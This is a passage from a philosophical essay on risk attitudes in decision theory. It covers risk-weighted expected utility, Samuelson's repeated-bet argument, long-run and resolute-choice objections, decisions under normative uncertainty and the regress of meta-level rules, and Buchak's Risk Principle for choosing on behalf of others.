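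Most other risk functions fail as well. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves that if two options are each repeated independently enough times, an agent with any continuous risk function will prefer the one with the higher average. If r(p) is lower than p at some probability, the agent will turn down some gamble at that probability in favor of one sure unit, even though the gamble's average is above one unit. Over a long enough series of such choices, she would do better by her own standard to adopt neutrality. If r(p) is higher than p somewhere, she will accept some gambles with an average below one unit, and over a long enough series she would prefer to have refused them. So among agents who value outcomes linearly and have continuous risk functions, only the risk-neutral one passes for every set of decisions.

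### One bet or a hundred

The economist Paul Samuelson considered an early version of this problem. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he describes offering lunch companions a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused, saying "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain," but offered to take a hundred such bets. The colleague felt virtually sure of coming out ahead overall, and was right about that, since the chance of losing money over a hundred tosses is less than one in 2,000.

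Samuelson replied that an expected-utility maximiser cannot decide by the probability of a gain alone. The hundred bets could lose $10,000, and that loss must count at its full disutility, however unlikely it is. Samuelson then proved that a person who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth they might reach along the way must also refuse any series of such bets. Whatever has happened so far, the person would rather not take the last bet, so a series of a hundred is worse than a series of ninety-nine. The same reasoning rules out the ninety-ninth bet, and so on down to the first. The theorem is a special case of self-endorsement, because it shows that someone whose utilities lead them to refuse each bet will also approve of a policy of refusing them all.

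Samuelson's argument depends on the condition about every level of wealth. In a final footnote, he grants that a long series might be acceptable to someone who would take single bets once they were richer. The square-root agent is such a person, since she refuses the gamble when she has nothing but would take it if she had one unit. *Adding Risks* (Ross 1999) shows that expected-utility maximisers can quite generally accept a long series of good bets that they would refuse one by one. So even on Samuelson's terms, the colleague's answer was a fallacy only if the colleague would have kept refusing single bets after winning several thousand dollars.

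Under REU, the colleague can refuse a single bet at every level of wealth and still accept the series. Samuelson's bet is the earlier choice with $100 as the unit and the sure unit subtracted from both sides. An agent who squares probabilities and values money linearly puts the value of a single bet at −$25, so she refuses it. She accepts any series of three or more, and would want over $4,000 to give up a series of a hundred. Many people share the colleague's preferences and find nothing odd in them, which looks like a success for the theory. But an agent whose attitude towards single bets does not endorse itself also has these preferences.

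Samuelson thought that the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which would divide the risk instead of adding to it. Any expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility function will take a favourable bet if it is small enough, because the curve is almost straight over a tiny range. But the agent who squares probabilities turns down a single bet at these odds however small the stakes, even two cents against one, so for her the problem extends to the smallest everyday risks.

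### A lifetime of gambles

Thoma (2019) presses this objection in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*. Few people are offered a choice between one bet and a hundred, but everyone faces a long series of small risks. One of Thoma's examples is the choice between cycling to work, which always takes the same time, and catching a train that may be early or late. Another is the choice between eating somewhere reliably bland and somewhere that may be excellent or awful. If the stakes match those of Samuelson's bet, an agent who squares probabilities will cycle both times if she plans two journeys together, but take the train every time if she plans three. She will also switch to the train if she plans two journeys and one lunch together, although the lunch has no effect on the journeys.

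The agent therefore needs to know how many decisions to consider at once. Thoma appeals to a common view among decision theorists, stated explicitly by James Joyce. A person can only ever think about part of her situation, but a decision based on that part is rational only if she has good reason to believe that she would decide the same way if she considered everything. An expected-utility maximiser with linear utility can usually meet this condition, because the values of independent gambles add up. A cautious follower of REU cannot, because she knows that if she considered her whole life, she would treat small gambles almost as a risk-neutral person does. Thoma concludes that REU is not a real alternative to expected utility for such gambles, and that it cannot justify the everyday caution that made it attractive.

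The argument also assumes that she will carry out a plan for her whole life. Suppose instead that she learns the result of each gamble before the next and decides afresh each time. At the last gamble she will prefer the sure unit. Foreseeing this, she will prefer it at the gamble before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier gamble, so she refuses them all. Thoma adds that this reasoning may not apply if she never knows which gamble will be the last, and in most of life people do not know. Even an agent who makes no binding plans might then accept a gamble because she expects enough similar ones to follow.

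### Planning and sticking to it

Defenders of REU usually appeal to resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan at the outset and sticks to it. The alternatives are myopic choice, in which she follows whichever plan she prefers at the moment, and sophisticated choice, in which she predicts her later choices and picks the best plan given those predictions.

Suppose someone offers, in the toss for ten units, to bind the agent to her plan for 0.1 units. If she is myopic, she sees no need for this and takes the sure unit if the choice arises, so her prospects are worth 3.25. If she is sophisticated, she pays, and her prospects are worth 3.34. If she is resolute, she declines the offer and gambles as planned, so her prospects are worth 3.44. The sophisticated agent pays for a result she could have had for free by keeping to her plan.

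Resolute choice also has a drawback. Zhao reports the philosopher Edward McClennen's argument that none of the three methods can meet all of three natural demands: that an agent keep to one plan throughout, that she choose as she would if a single decision settled everything, and that she be free to ignore the past when she makes each decision. Myopic choice violates the first, sophisticated choice the second and resolute choice the third. McClennen would give up the third. Zhao agrees, arguing that a person who thinks of herself as existing over time has to give her long-term preferences some authority over her momentary ones, as she does when she exercises for her health.

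A critic can answer that the agent who has lost the toss can no longer win ten units, and that it is odd for her to give up a sure unit she now prefers because of something that could have happened but did not. A plan may also be unable to bind anyone in this way. On one view of agency, a person can no more choose for her later self than for a colleague, though she can offer incentives or remove options.

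If a cautious agent can be resolute, sticking to a plan once she has chosen it, then she would choose her own attitude. She would use it only once, to pick a plan for everything that follows. That choice is a single known decision, and an agent with any risk attitude would choose that same attitude for a single known decision. This has the drawback Thoma describes, because a cautious agent will pick a plan of accepting most small favourable gambles.

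Some defenders may prefer to say only that REU applies to whole plans, not single choices. That deals with the three independent gambles. All three are open when she decides, so if she considers them together, she will accept them without ever acting against her current preference. It does not help with the coin toss unless she is also resolute, because she must keep counting the ten units after she has failed to win them. Taking a whole life into account may also undermine the original case for the theory. Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue in *No escape from Allais* that REU struggles to deliver the usual Allais choices in that setting. The first option was attractive because it guaranteed a million dollars, but no one's life as a whole has a guaranteed outcome.

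One could relax all this and let each person decide how far ahead to look. Thoma objects that we could then infer little about how anyone behaves from their risk function. For small gambles, how many a person considers together can matter more than how cautious she is. An agent who squares probabilities but considers three gambles at a time will accept them, while an agent with the less cautious function r(p) = p^1.7 who considers one at a time will refuse, since each is worth only 0.92 to her.

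### What caution survives

Thoma's conclusion applies to small stakes, and Wilkinson argues that it leaves out a great deal. If two options have the same average, a cautious agent will prefer the safer one however often she repeats the choice. When the stakes are large, the agent who squares probabilities will still refuse to swap 1,000 sure units for an even chance of 3,000, even if she faces a hundred small gambles elsewhere in her life, because their combined spread is tiny compared with that of the one bet. Wilkinson gives the examples of a political leader deciding whether to start a war and an elderly philanthropist deciding where to leave a fortune. Zhao, who argues that nearly everyone should maximise expected moral value in nearly every decision, also makes an exception for a decision whose stakes far outweigh all the others.

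The number of repetitions needed can be enormous. In one of Wilkinson's cases, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of curing 101. Wilkinson says that a donor who squares probabilities would switch to the gamble if the choice came up eleven times. This must be a slip, because such a donor would value eleven gambles at about 1.1 cures and eleven safe options at 11. The donor would need to face the choice more than 300,000 times, because the gamble cures only 1 per cent more people on average and its results vary very widely. The correction helps Wilkinson's case, since no donor will live long enough to face the choice that many times.

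A cautious person may therefore find that neither r(p) = p nor r(p) = p² is the best policy over a normal life by her own standard. She would do better to act neutrally in frequent, small and independent gambles and cautiously in rare, large ones. If she values outcomes linearly, no single risk function applied to one choice at a time gives that result, because REU treats a gamble for pennies exactly like the same gamble for a fortune. Thoma makes a related point about designers who settle many artificial agents' choices at once and so can consider the whole series from the start.

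### When other people can see the attitude

The proof that expected utility endorses itself assumed that adopting an attitude has no side effects. In the game of chicken, it does. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. The first driver gets these results:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6 | 2 |
| Go straight | 7 | 0 |

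Suppose the first driver cannot read the other and treats the two possibilities as equally likely. If she is risk-neutral, she values swerving at 4 and going straight at 3.5, so she swerves. If she squares probabilities, she values them at 3 and 1.75, so she still swerves. But if she is risk-seeking, with r(p) = √p, she values swerving at 4.83 and going straight at 4.95, so she goes straight.

Suppose that the other driver has the same payoffs and can see which attitude she has. If she is neutral or cautious, the other driver expects her to swerve and goes straight, so she gets 2. If she is risk-seeking, the other driver swerves and she gets 7. Choosing between a certain 7 and a certain 2 involves no risk, so she would choose to be risk-seeking whatever attitude she began with, even if she began as an expected-utility maximiser.

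The advantage depends on the attitude being visible and hard to drop at the last moment. It also depends on the other driver being unable to do the same, because two risk-seeking drivers will crash. In other settings, it helps to be known as cautious. A borrower with that reputation, for example, may get a cheaper loan.

### Whether an attitude has to endorse itself

Defenders of REU can use these strategic cases to reply more radically, by denying that a rational attitude must endorse itself. The game of chicken shows that an attitude can be useful to have without being a good guide to choice, and nobody concludes from it that maximising expected utility is irrational. A defender can say the same about the coin toss. The cautious agent has reason to wish she were disposed to gamble, but if she lacks that disposition when she chooses, she has reason to take the sure unit.

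The two cases differ in a way that weakens this reply. In chicken, the attitude has its effect by changing what the other driver does. In the coin toss, nobody else responds to the agent's attitude, and only her own later choice can keep her from carrying out the plan she prefers. An orthodox theorist can therefore limit the self-endorsement requirement to cases where attitudes have no side effects. Expected utility meets this narrower requirement and REU with r(p) = p² does not, which counts somewhat against REU.

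Self-endorsement may not count for much in a risk attitude's favor, because some very unreasonable attitudes also endorse themselves. An agent might look only at the worst that could happen, and so always pick the option with the best worst outcome. In REU, her risk function is zero for every probability below one. Someone who never leaves the house for fear of an accident may have this attitude. No other attitude could give her a better worst outcome over all the decisions she might face, so hers endorses itself. It also does so over any number of independent gambles, because the worst total is the sum of the worst results. Wilkinson's theorem does not apply to her, because her risk function jumps at certainty. The attitude of looking only at the best possible outcome endorses itself for similar reasons.

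So the test rejects moderate caution about value and accepts the most extreme caution. Anyone who finds the moderate attitude more reasonable should hesitate to treat self-endorsement as the sign of a reasonable attitude. It is better evidence of whether an agent can safely make decisions one at a time. An expected-utility maximiser who takes her total into account can do so, and so can someone who cares only about the worst case. But a moderately cautious agent can gain by settling her policy before the decisions begin and finding a way to bind herself to it.

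## Not knowing which risk attitude is right, and whether the questions ever end

Self-endorsement does little to show which risk attitude is correct, since risk neutrality and the most extreme caution both pass that test. Suppose someone gives equal credence, or degree of belief, to two standards for judging gambles. One is risk-neutral, and the other averages the square roots of the possible values instead of the values themselves. She can take either 37 units of value for sure or a gamble that pays 100 or nothing at even odds. By the neutral standard, the gamble's certainty equivalent is 50, so she should take it. By the cautious standard, the average square root is 5, so the certainty equivalent is 5² = 25 and she should take the sure 37.

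She can treat her doubt as another gamble. Taking the sure amount gives her 37 whichever standard is correct, while gambling gives her the equivalent of either 50 or 25, depending on the standard. If she is risk-neutral about which standard is correct, she values gambling at 37.5 and gambles. If she applies the square-root rule again, to 50 and 25, the average square root is about 6.04 and gambling is worth about 36.4, so she takes the sure 37.

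The meta-level attitude matters only in a narrow band. The two standards lead to different choices whenever the sure amount is between 25 and 50, but the two ways of handling her doubt do so only when it is between 36.4 and 37.5. If the sure amount stays at 37, the two ways of handling her doubt lead to different choices only if her credence in the neutral standard is between 48 and about 52 per cent. The band is narrow because 25 and 50 are much closer together than 0 and 100, and with a smoothly curved utility function the deduction for risk is roughly proportional to the square of the spread.

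Other kinds of caution make the band wider. An agent who squares probabilities also values the original gamble at 25, but she values an even chance of 50 or 25 at 31.25, so her band runs from 31.25 to 37.5. It is wider because the amount she deducts for risk shrinks only in proportion to the spread between the outcomes. The band is wider still if one of the candidate standards is extreme. If the cautious standard were based only on the worst outcome, the gamble would be worth 50 under one standard and nothing under the other. Averaging those values gives 25, while both kinds of meta-level caution give 12.5.

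### What there is to be unsure about

The example assumes that one of the two standards is correct, which not everyone would accept. Someone sure that Buchak is right to allow a range of reasonable attitudes could wonder which one they have, or would like to have, but not which one is correct. Doubt about which is correct makes more sense for someone torn between Buchak and the orthodox theorists.

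Such a person risks a mistake whether she gambles or takes the sure 37. The orthodox theory requires risk neutrality, so she chooses badly by taking the 37 if that theory is right. Buchak's theory permits people to be risk-neutral but requires them to choose by the attitude they have, so a cautious person who gambles chooses badly if Buchak is right. She could avoid both errors only by becoming risk-neutral. As long as she stays cautious, she has to decide how to weigh one possible mistake against the other.

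### Risk about facts and risk about value

Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, model a person who is unsure about both the facts and the correct standard of value. She has a credence in each possible standard, called a valuation. A valuation assigns a number to every option, including lotteries over several outcomes. The value of her choice depends on which outcome occurs (empirical risk) and which valuation is correct (normative risk).

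In their example, she gives equal credence to two valuations and compares two options. The first, the disputed option, is certain to lead to an outcome worth 4 on one valuation and 0 on the other. The second is a coin toss between an outcome worth 4 on both valuations and one worth 0 on both. Either option gives her an even chance of 4 or 0, but the risk is purely normative in the disputed option and purely empirical in the toss. Both valuations are risk-averse, and the toss is worth 1 on each, as it would be if both squared probabilities.

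The most widely discussed way to handle normative uncertainty is to work out how good the option is by each valuation and then average the results, weighted by credence:

V(a) = Σ Pr(v) × v(a)

The disputed option gets 2, the average of 4 and 0, and the toss gets 1, the average of 1 and 1. She is certain that caution is right, yet this method deducts for risk only when the risk is about facts.

A second method combines the two sources of risk before evaluating anything:

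V(a) = Σ Pr(v) × v(pₐ)

Here pₐ is the lottery over amounts of value that the option offers once she takes both kinds of uncertainty into account. For each option, pₐ is an even chance of 4 or 0. This lottery is worth 1 on both valuations, so both options are worth 1.

She has two remaining methods. In the first, she imagines learning both the outcome and the correct valuation, notes the value in each case and averages those values. No risk remains when she evaluates each case, so both options are worth 2. In the second, she imagines learning the outcome but not the correct valuation. The disputed option is then worth 1 and the toss is worth 2.

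Dietrich and Jabarian describe each method by its attitude to each kind of risk. A method is neutral to a kind of risk if it makes no deduction for it, and impartial if it adopts whatever attitude she believes to be correct. They gave the methods one set of names in 2018 and another in 2021:

| Name in 2018 | Name in 2021 | Empirical risk | Normative risk | Disputed option | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
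| Expected value | Standard Expectationalism | impartial | neutral | 2 | 1 |
| Impartial value | Ex-Ante Expectationalism | impartial | impartial | 1 | 1 |
| Fully expectational value | Ex-Post Expectationalism | neutral | neutral | 2 | 2 |
| Dual expected value | Reverse Expectationalism | neutral | impartial | 1 | 2 |

The later names refer to when the evaluation happens. *Ex ante* means before she learns anything, and *ex post* means after she has learned everything. There are many methods in between, because she could imagine learning any part of the truth first. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all of these methods give the same result if and only if she is certain that the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes. Someone certain of risk neutrality can therefore use whichever method is easiest, but anyone who thinks that caution about value might be right has to choose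 between them.

### Whether to treat the two kinds of risk alike

In the first version of the paper, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) conditionally defend the method that is impartial to both kinds of risk, because it respects a person's beliefs about risk and does not impose an attitude on her. They object that the usual method overrules those beliefs. In the example, it ranks the disputed option above the toss, although she is certain that she should be cautious and the chances of 4 and 0 are the same. In a 2019 version, *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, they call impartiality a natural default unless there is a convincing argument for a particular meta-level attitude. The 2021 version sets out the options and leaves the defence of impartiality for elsewhere.

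One could object that a person may be certain how to treat coin tosses but not how to treat doubts about value. The valuation on which the disputed option is worth 4 leaves no room for doubt about that figure, so it seems odd to use it to judge a lottery in which it may be mistaken. Dietrich and Jabarian intend this mismatch. They take only the valuation's attitude to spread and apply it to a lottery that is not part of the valuation itself. This seems reasonable if the case for caution is that a guaranteed minimum is worth having, because someone who wants to guarantee at least a moderately good result should not care whether the threat comes from the facts or from her ignorance of what is good.

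Impartiality helps less when she is unsure about risk attitudes themselves, as in the case of the sure 37. The two standards in that case agree on how good 100 and 0 are and disagree only about how to weigh the chance of each, so in this model the gamble carries no normative risk. The impartial method and the usual one both average 50 and 25 to get 37.5, the other two give 50, and none of the four gives 36.4. A method that is impartial to all risk therefore handles doubt about risk attitudes as a person who is risk-neutral at the meta-level would.

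In slides for a workshop in Paris, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) consider whether averaging at the last step lets risk neutrality in "through the back door". They answer that each figure in the average already includes a deduction for all the risk in the option, so a further deduction would be a double risk premium. But the figures can differ only if the valuations incorporate different risk attitudes. In their example both figures are 1, so even a very cautious person would have no reason to deduct again. The question of a second deduction arises only for someone unsure which risk attitude is right, and the 2021 paper sets aside the question of what impartiality requires of her.

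The value of 37.5 already includes half of the cautious standard's deduction of 25, in line with her credence in that standard. Lowering it to 36.4 deducts about one more unit because she does not know how large the deduction should be. It is hard to say what this extra deduction protects her from, since the gamble will leave her with 100 or nothing, never with 50 or 25. The extra deduction makes sense if choosing badly by the correct standard is a loss in itself, whatever she ends up with. Otherwise, the objection that it is double counting looks right.

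### Putting the standards on one scale

All these methods add up numbers from rival standards, which assumes that 4 units by one standard are worth the same as 4 units by another. Dietrich and Jabarian call their assumptions about measuring and comparing value "strong and debatable". They also note that the usual method assumes less than the others, because it only has to compare differences in value between standards, not absolute levels.

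To see why levels matter to a cautious person, suppose that both valuations square probabilities and that the first now rates every outcome 10 units higher. The usual method gives the disputed option 7 and the toss 6, up from 2 and 1, so the gap is unchanged. Under the impartial method, the disputed option becomes an even chance of 14 or 0, worth 3.5, and the toss becomes an equal chance of 14, 10, 4 or 0, worth 4. They were tied before, but now the toss is better. Caution gives extra weight to the worst possibilities, so a cautious person has to know which combinations of fact and standard are worst.

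The problem is milder when the standards differ only about risk, because they then agree on the value of anything certain. She can therefore express each standard's assessment of a gamble as a sure amount, its certainty equivalent, which is where the figures of 50 and 25 come from. She could instead compare utilities, scaled so that nothing has a utility of 0 and the top prize has a utility of 100 by both standards. The gamble then has an expected utility of 50 by each standard, and the sure 37 has a utility of 37 by the neutral standard and 60.8 by the cautious one. The average for the sure amount is 48.9, so she still gambles. On this scale, though, she would gamble against any sure amount up to 38.2, rather than the 37.5 she gets from certainty equivalents. Changing the scale moves her cut-off by about 0.7, and being cautious at the meta-level moves it by about 1.1. An arbitrary-looking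 choice of scale may thus matter nearly as much as the meta-level attitude she has worked hard to settle.

Riedener (2015), in *Maximising expected value*, gives an axiomatic case for neutrality across standards. The theorem derives averaging from the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a Pareto condition that ties overall betterness to what the standards agree on. It assumes that all the standards are precisely comparable, and Riedener argues that some plausible ones may not be. Another difficulty is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions include independence, which the Allais choices violate. Someone who is unsure whether caution about value is rational is already unsure about this premise of the proof.

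### A question about every answer

The person with the sure 37 needs a rule for weighing 50 against 25. Suppose she is unsure about that rule too, and gives equal credence to averaging and to the square-root rule. She then has two values for the gamble, 37.5 and 36.4, and needs another rule for weighing those. If she is unsure about that rule, she needs a further one, and this sequence has no obvious end.

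In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney uses the problem to argue against internalism, the view that every rule of rational choice applies to people only if they believe it, or at least believe what it implies for their choice. On this view, someone unsure between two conflicting rules needs a higher rule for acting on her doubt. A reasonable person has at least a little doubt about the rules at every level, because the questions are hard and she has little evidence. So she could never rationally choose anything, even if she had unlimited time and reasoning took no effort. Tarsney finds this unacceptable and concludes that internalism is false and that at least one rule must apply to people whatever they believe about it.

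The argument depends on the claim that doubt at every level leaves her without an answer. In the example, though, the two values were 25 units apart at the first step and only about one unit apart at the second. If they keep getting closer, she could be unsure at every level and still know what to do.

### When the answers converge

Philip Trammell proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, the values do come together. In Trammell's terms, a person has rules for judging acts when she is unsure of the facts, rules for judging acts when she is unsure which of those rules is right, and so on upwards. Every act has a single, well-defined value for her if:

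- she gives credence to only a finite number of rules, all of which put acts on one common scale
- each rule is complete, so that it gives every act a value in every case
- each rule is continuous, so that slightly different inputs give slightly different values
- each rule is compromising, so that it puts an act strictly between the lowest and highest values it might have, unless those are equal
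- the same rule is correct at every level, so that her credences are also the same at every level

Trammell's example is a coin toss worth 0 or 1. Someone splits her credence equally between taking the average and a more cautious rule, which takes the midpoint between the average and the lowest possible value. At the first level, the toss is worth 1/2 by averaging and 1/4 by the cautious rule, halfway between 1/2 and 0. At the second level, she applies both rules to those two results. Averaging gives 3/8, and the cautious rule gives 5/16, halfway between 3/8 and the lower result of 1/4.

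| Level | Averaging | Cautious rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 (0.500) | 1/4 (0.250) | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/8 (0.375) | 5/16 (0.313) | 1/16 |
| 3 | 11/32 (0.344) | 21/64 (0.328) | 1/64 |
| 4 | 43/128 (0.336) | 85/256 (0.332) | 1/256 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both columns converge on 1/3. The general proof is similar. Because the rules compromise, the lowest value rises and the highest value falls at every level, so each approaches a limit. If the two limits differed, applying the rules once more would bring the values even closer together, which continuity does not allow.

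For an even chance of two values, Trammell's cautious rule gives the same result as squaring probabilities. The example therefore also describes the gamble for 100 units if the cautious standard squares probabilities instead of averaging square roots. The third-level values are then 34.4 and 32.8. Both are below 37, so she should take the sure amount, although averaging at the second level alone would have led her to gamble. With the square-root rule, the third-level values are 36.964 and 36.962, so she should again refuse the gamble. Under either rule, she needs to go only one level beyond the point where the choice seemed to depend on her meta-level attitude.

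The final value of 1/3 is lower than the 3/8 she would get by averaging once and stopping. She gives half her credence to caution at every level, so each level lowers the value a little more. A person who has doubts at every level is therefore more cautious than one who has the same doubts about the first level but is sure that she should average them.

If she compares the toss with a sure 1/3, the two options are exactly equal in value, but no finite number of steps will show it. At every step, the toss comes out slightly better by averaging and slightly worse by the cautious rule. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli had hoped that each step back would rule out at least one of the remaining options. This case shows that doubts can have a definite answer even if no step rules anything out. She can find the answer by proving where the two series converge, as Trammell does.

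Trammell also uses the requirement of a common scale to answer an example from William MacAskill. In it, a person divides her credence between averaging values and averaging their square roots, and rescales the results after each step. Her two acts swap values every time, so the process never settles. Trammell argues that the scale has to stay the same from one level to the next, because a value at any level represents how choiceworthy the act would be for her if she knew the correct rule there. Trammell also rejects MacAskill's square-root rule because its results depend on the units in which she measures value. The square-root standard in the case of the sure 37 avoids this problem by converting its results back into sure amounts, but it needs a zero point that is not arbitrary, whereas squaring probabilities works with any units and any zero point.

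A second theorem does not require continuity or one correct rule for all levels. The values may then still differ after infinitely many steps. Trammell points out that the decision-maker could ask how to deal with the remaining difference, and so begin a new series of levels above all the finite ones. If every rule compromises, the values come together somewhere in this longer series. It is hard to see how a real person could be guided by that, but it shows that an endless series of questions need not leave the answer open.

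### Rules that do not compromise

Trammell calls a rule stubborn if it does not compromise. The rule of looking only at the worst case is stubborn, because it gives an act its lowest possible value, however unlikely. Someone who uses this rule to choose among rules will choose it again, and it also prevails when a person is unsure which rule is right.

Suppose a person must choose between an act with a 99 per cent chance of being worth 1, and otherwise worth nothing, and an act worth 0.0001 for sure. At every level, she gives 99 per cent of her credence to averaging and 1 per cent to looking only at the worst case. At the first level, the first act is worth 0.99 by averaging and nothing by the worst-case rule. At the second level, averaging those two results gives 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, and the worst-case rule still gives nothing. Each further level multiplies the higher value by 0.99, so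 it falls towards zero. By the 917th level it is below 0.0001, so the second act is better by both rules, and her 1 per cent credence in the worst-case rule has led her to give up a 99 per cent chance of 1 for a certain 0.0001.

If she also gives some credence to looking only at the best case, the values never converge, because at every level the first act is worth 0 by one rule and 1 by the other. Trammell takes some comfort in compromise being able to spread too. If at some levels she gives credence only to compromising rules, and such levels keep recurring, the values still converge. But this doesn't help somebody who thinks the same rule is correct at every level. If she thinks the worst-case rule might be right at the ninth level, she must also think it might be right at the tenth.

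Tarsney adds that several well-known rules fail Trammell's conditions. One is My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory one finds most probable. In the case of the sure 37, she would gamble with 51 per cent credence in the neutral standard but refuse with 49 per cent, because her cut-off would drop from 50 to 25. Tarsney also argues that an ideally rational person should give some credence to infinitely many rules, whose values for an act may have no upper or lower limit. Convergence can then fail even if every rule compromises.

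These objections leave Trammell's result intact for a person who hesitates only between moderate attitudes, which may describe many people who think about investments or insurance. But the result requires her to rule out the worst-case rule completely, since even a small doubt is enough to change the answer. It therefore depends heavily on her certainty that the correct rule compromises, and Trammell grants that such certainty may be rare.

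### Rules that apply whatever a person believes

The philosopher Brian Weatherson avoids the regress by denying that there are any norms for dealing with normative uncertainty. In his view, the correct standard applies to everyone, including people who have good reason to reject it. The person offered the sure 37 should therefore gamble if risk neutrality is correct and take the 37 if the cautious standard is correct, even though she is evenly divided between them.

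Weatherson's view has some uncomfortable results. Tarsney imagines someone convinced by compelling arguments that eating factory-farmed meat is almost certainly seriously wrong. If eating it is in fact permissible and slightly better for her than any other diet, Weatherson's view implies that she ought to eat it. The view also doesn't help the person with the sure 37, who doesn't know which standard is correct. Weatherson can answer that every theory eventually judges people by some standard they might sincerely reject. Even Trammell's theorem assumes that an act's value lies between the values the candidate rules give it, and someone could doubt that too.

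Tarsney accepts that one rule has to apply regardless of belief, but puts it one level higher. The rule is the enkratic principle, roughly that a person should act in line with her own beliefs about what she has reason to do. Tarsney mostly works with a precise version, on which she should maximise expected choiceworthiness. She averages over her doubts about what matters, such as whether a utilitarian or a Kantian is right about morality, but need not consider any doubts about averaging itself. Tarsney argues that being rational consists in responding well to one's beliefs about the reasons for and against an option, and that beliefs about what rationality requires are not of that kind.

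This distinction excludes doubts about risk attitudes. If both standards value the gamble's possible results at 100 and 0, they agree about her reasons and differ only on how a rational person should respond to uncertainty. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the gamble a value of 50, so she should take it however confident she is that caution is right. The regress ends, but only because the theory settles the dispute about caution in favour of neutrality. An exception is a person who thinks that exposure to risk is bad in itself, because her caution is then a belief about reasons.

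Tarsney's preferred version of the principle does not have this result. It forbids an option only if some other option is at least as likely to reach each level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some of them. The gamble is more likely to reach 100 and the sure amount is more likely to reach 37, so she may choose either. This version stops the regress without requiring a particular degree of caution. But it permits any risk attitude that respects this condition, including r(p) = p and r(p) = p², so someone who wanted to know which one to adopt still has no answer.

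### Stopping

Most people never reach the third level, and one could hold that they do nothing wrong. Sepielli distinguishes conscious uncertainty from the kind a person has about anything she would not bet her life on. He has the second kind about guitar strings and can simply play a chord. On a banjo, he is consciously unsure and has to work the chord out. Similarly, a person might act on a rule for weighing 50 against 25 without feeling any doubt, even though she would admit that the rule could be wrong.

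Sepielli concedes that this explains how people manage to act, not whether they are right to. A reckless investor, for example, may feel no doubt. He thinks higher rules make a choice less reckless but not entirely safe, so acting on an unexamined rule is better at the second level than at the first, and better still at the third. The case of the sure 37 fits this view. She may lose 13 units (50 − 37) or 12 units (37 − 25) by acting on the wrong standard at the first level, but only about half a unit by acting on the wrong rule at the second.

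Deciding how to decide is itself a decision, and so is deciding how to do that, but in daily life people stop somewhere. Hanti Lin argued in 2014 that, given the burden of thinking, stopping is justified once further deliberation is no longer clearly better than choosing one of the available acts. By that test, the person with the sure 37 could reasonably stop after the second level. Another hour's thought is not worthwhile if she must give up more than half a unit of value for it.

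Trammell asks where unlimited reflection would lead, while Lin asks how much a person with limited time should reflect. The two can give different advice. Someone with a 1 per cent credence in the worst-case rule who stops after a few levels will still find that, by the rule she thinks almost certainly right, the act with a 99 per cent chance of success is far better. She would have to continue for more than 900 levels before that changed. Lin's argument gives her a good reason not to continue that far, but only because her time is limited.

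## Choosing for one person whose risk attitude is unknown

Someone who chooses for another person may have to justify the choice to them afterwards, whereas someone who chooses only for herself can stop reflecting and act on whatever rule she trusts, because nobody else has to live with the result. In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, is in moderate pain, and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but would make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would leave a pulled muscle only mildly painful. Buchak thinks that a person could reasonably choose either treatment for himself, but that a helper who does not know his attitude to risk should apply ice. A helper who applied heat would deserve criticism even if the acquaintance did have a spasm and would have chosen heat himself.

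If the four outcomes are evenly spaced, with intense pain worth 0, moderate pain 1, mild pain 2 and relief 3, heat and ice both average 1.5. A risk-neutral helper then has no reason to prefer either, but a helper who squares probabilities values heat at 0.75 and ice at 1.25. With these numbers, only caution about value can explain why ice is the better choice.

Buchak generalises from such cases to the Risk Principle: someone who decides for another person should use that person's risk attitude if she knows it, and should otherwise assume that he has the most cautious attitude within reason. Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for a friend whose tastes one does not know, where the buyer may pick chocolate because most people like it, or for no reason at all. But the fact that most people would risk the heat would not justify applying it if a sizeable minority would refuse.

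### How cautious a reasonable person can be

The principle depends heavily on which attitudes count as reasonable. If every coherent attitude counted, the most cautious one would give weight only to the worst outcome, and a helper could never apply heat, however unlikely a pulled muscle was. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) excludes that attitude because it gives no weight to the chance of something better. A less extreme attitude can also be too cautious. In her example, it would be unreasonable for someone to choose a career in law with a 99 per cent chance of success over a career in music that has a 98 per cent chance and is worth ten times as much to them.

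Buchak suggests, very tentatively, that a reasonable person can care about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, but not much more. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, expresses this limit as r(0.5) = 1/6. At that limit, an even chance of three units or nothing is worth 0.5 units, so an adviser who followed the Risk Principle would choose one sure unit for a stranger instead. The adviser would accept the gamble only if the prize were more than six units, while a client who squares probabilities would accept it for anything over four, and a risk-neutral client for anything over two. Buchak thinks most people are far less cautious than the limit, so the adviser will often refuse gambles the client would have taken.

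The Risk Principle is also more extreme than it looks, because it is a worst-case rule for choosing among attitudes. Among people who agree about how good the outcomes are, the most cautious person never values an option more highly than anyone else does. So following the principle means ranking each option by the lowest value any reasonable person would give it. Buchak rejects the worst-case rule for choosing among gambles because it ignores every outcome except the worst, but her principle likewise ignores every reasonable attitude except the most cautious, no matter how few people have it.

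### Complaints about losses and missed gains

Buchak defends the principle by asking how the helper could justify her choice afterwards. If the helper applied ice and he had a spasm, she can say that it might have been a pulled muscle, which heat would have made much worse. If she applied heat and he had a pulled muscle, she can only say that it might have been a spasm, which heat would have relieved. Buchak finds this answer irresponsible. She concludes that people can demand a stronger justification when they end up worse off, so the default should not be risk neutrality. They can still demand some justification when they end up well but could have done better, so the default should not be the worst-case rule either.

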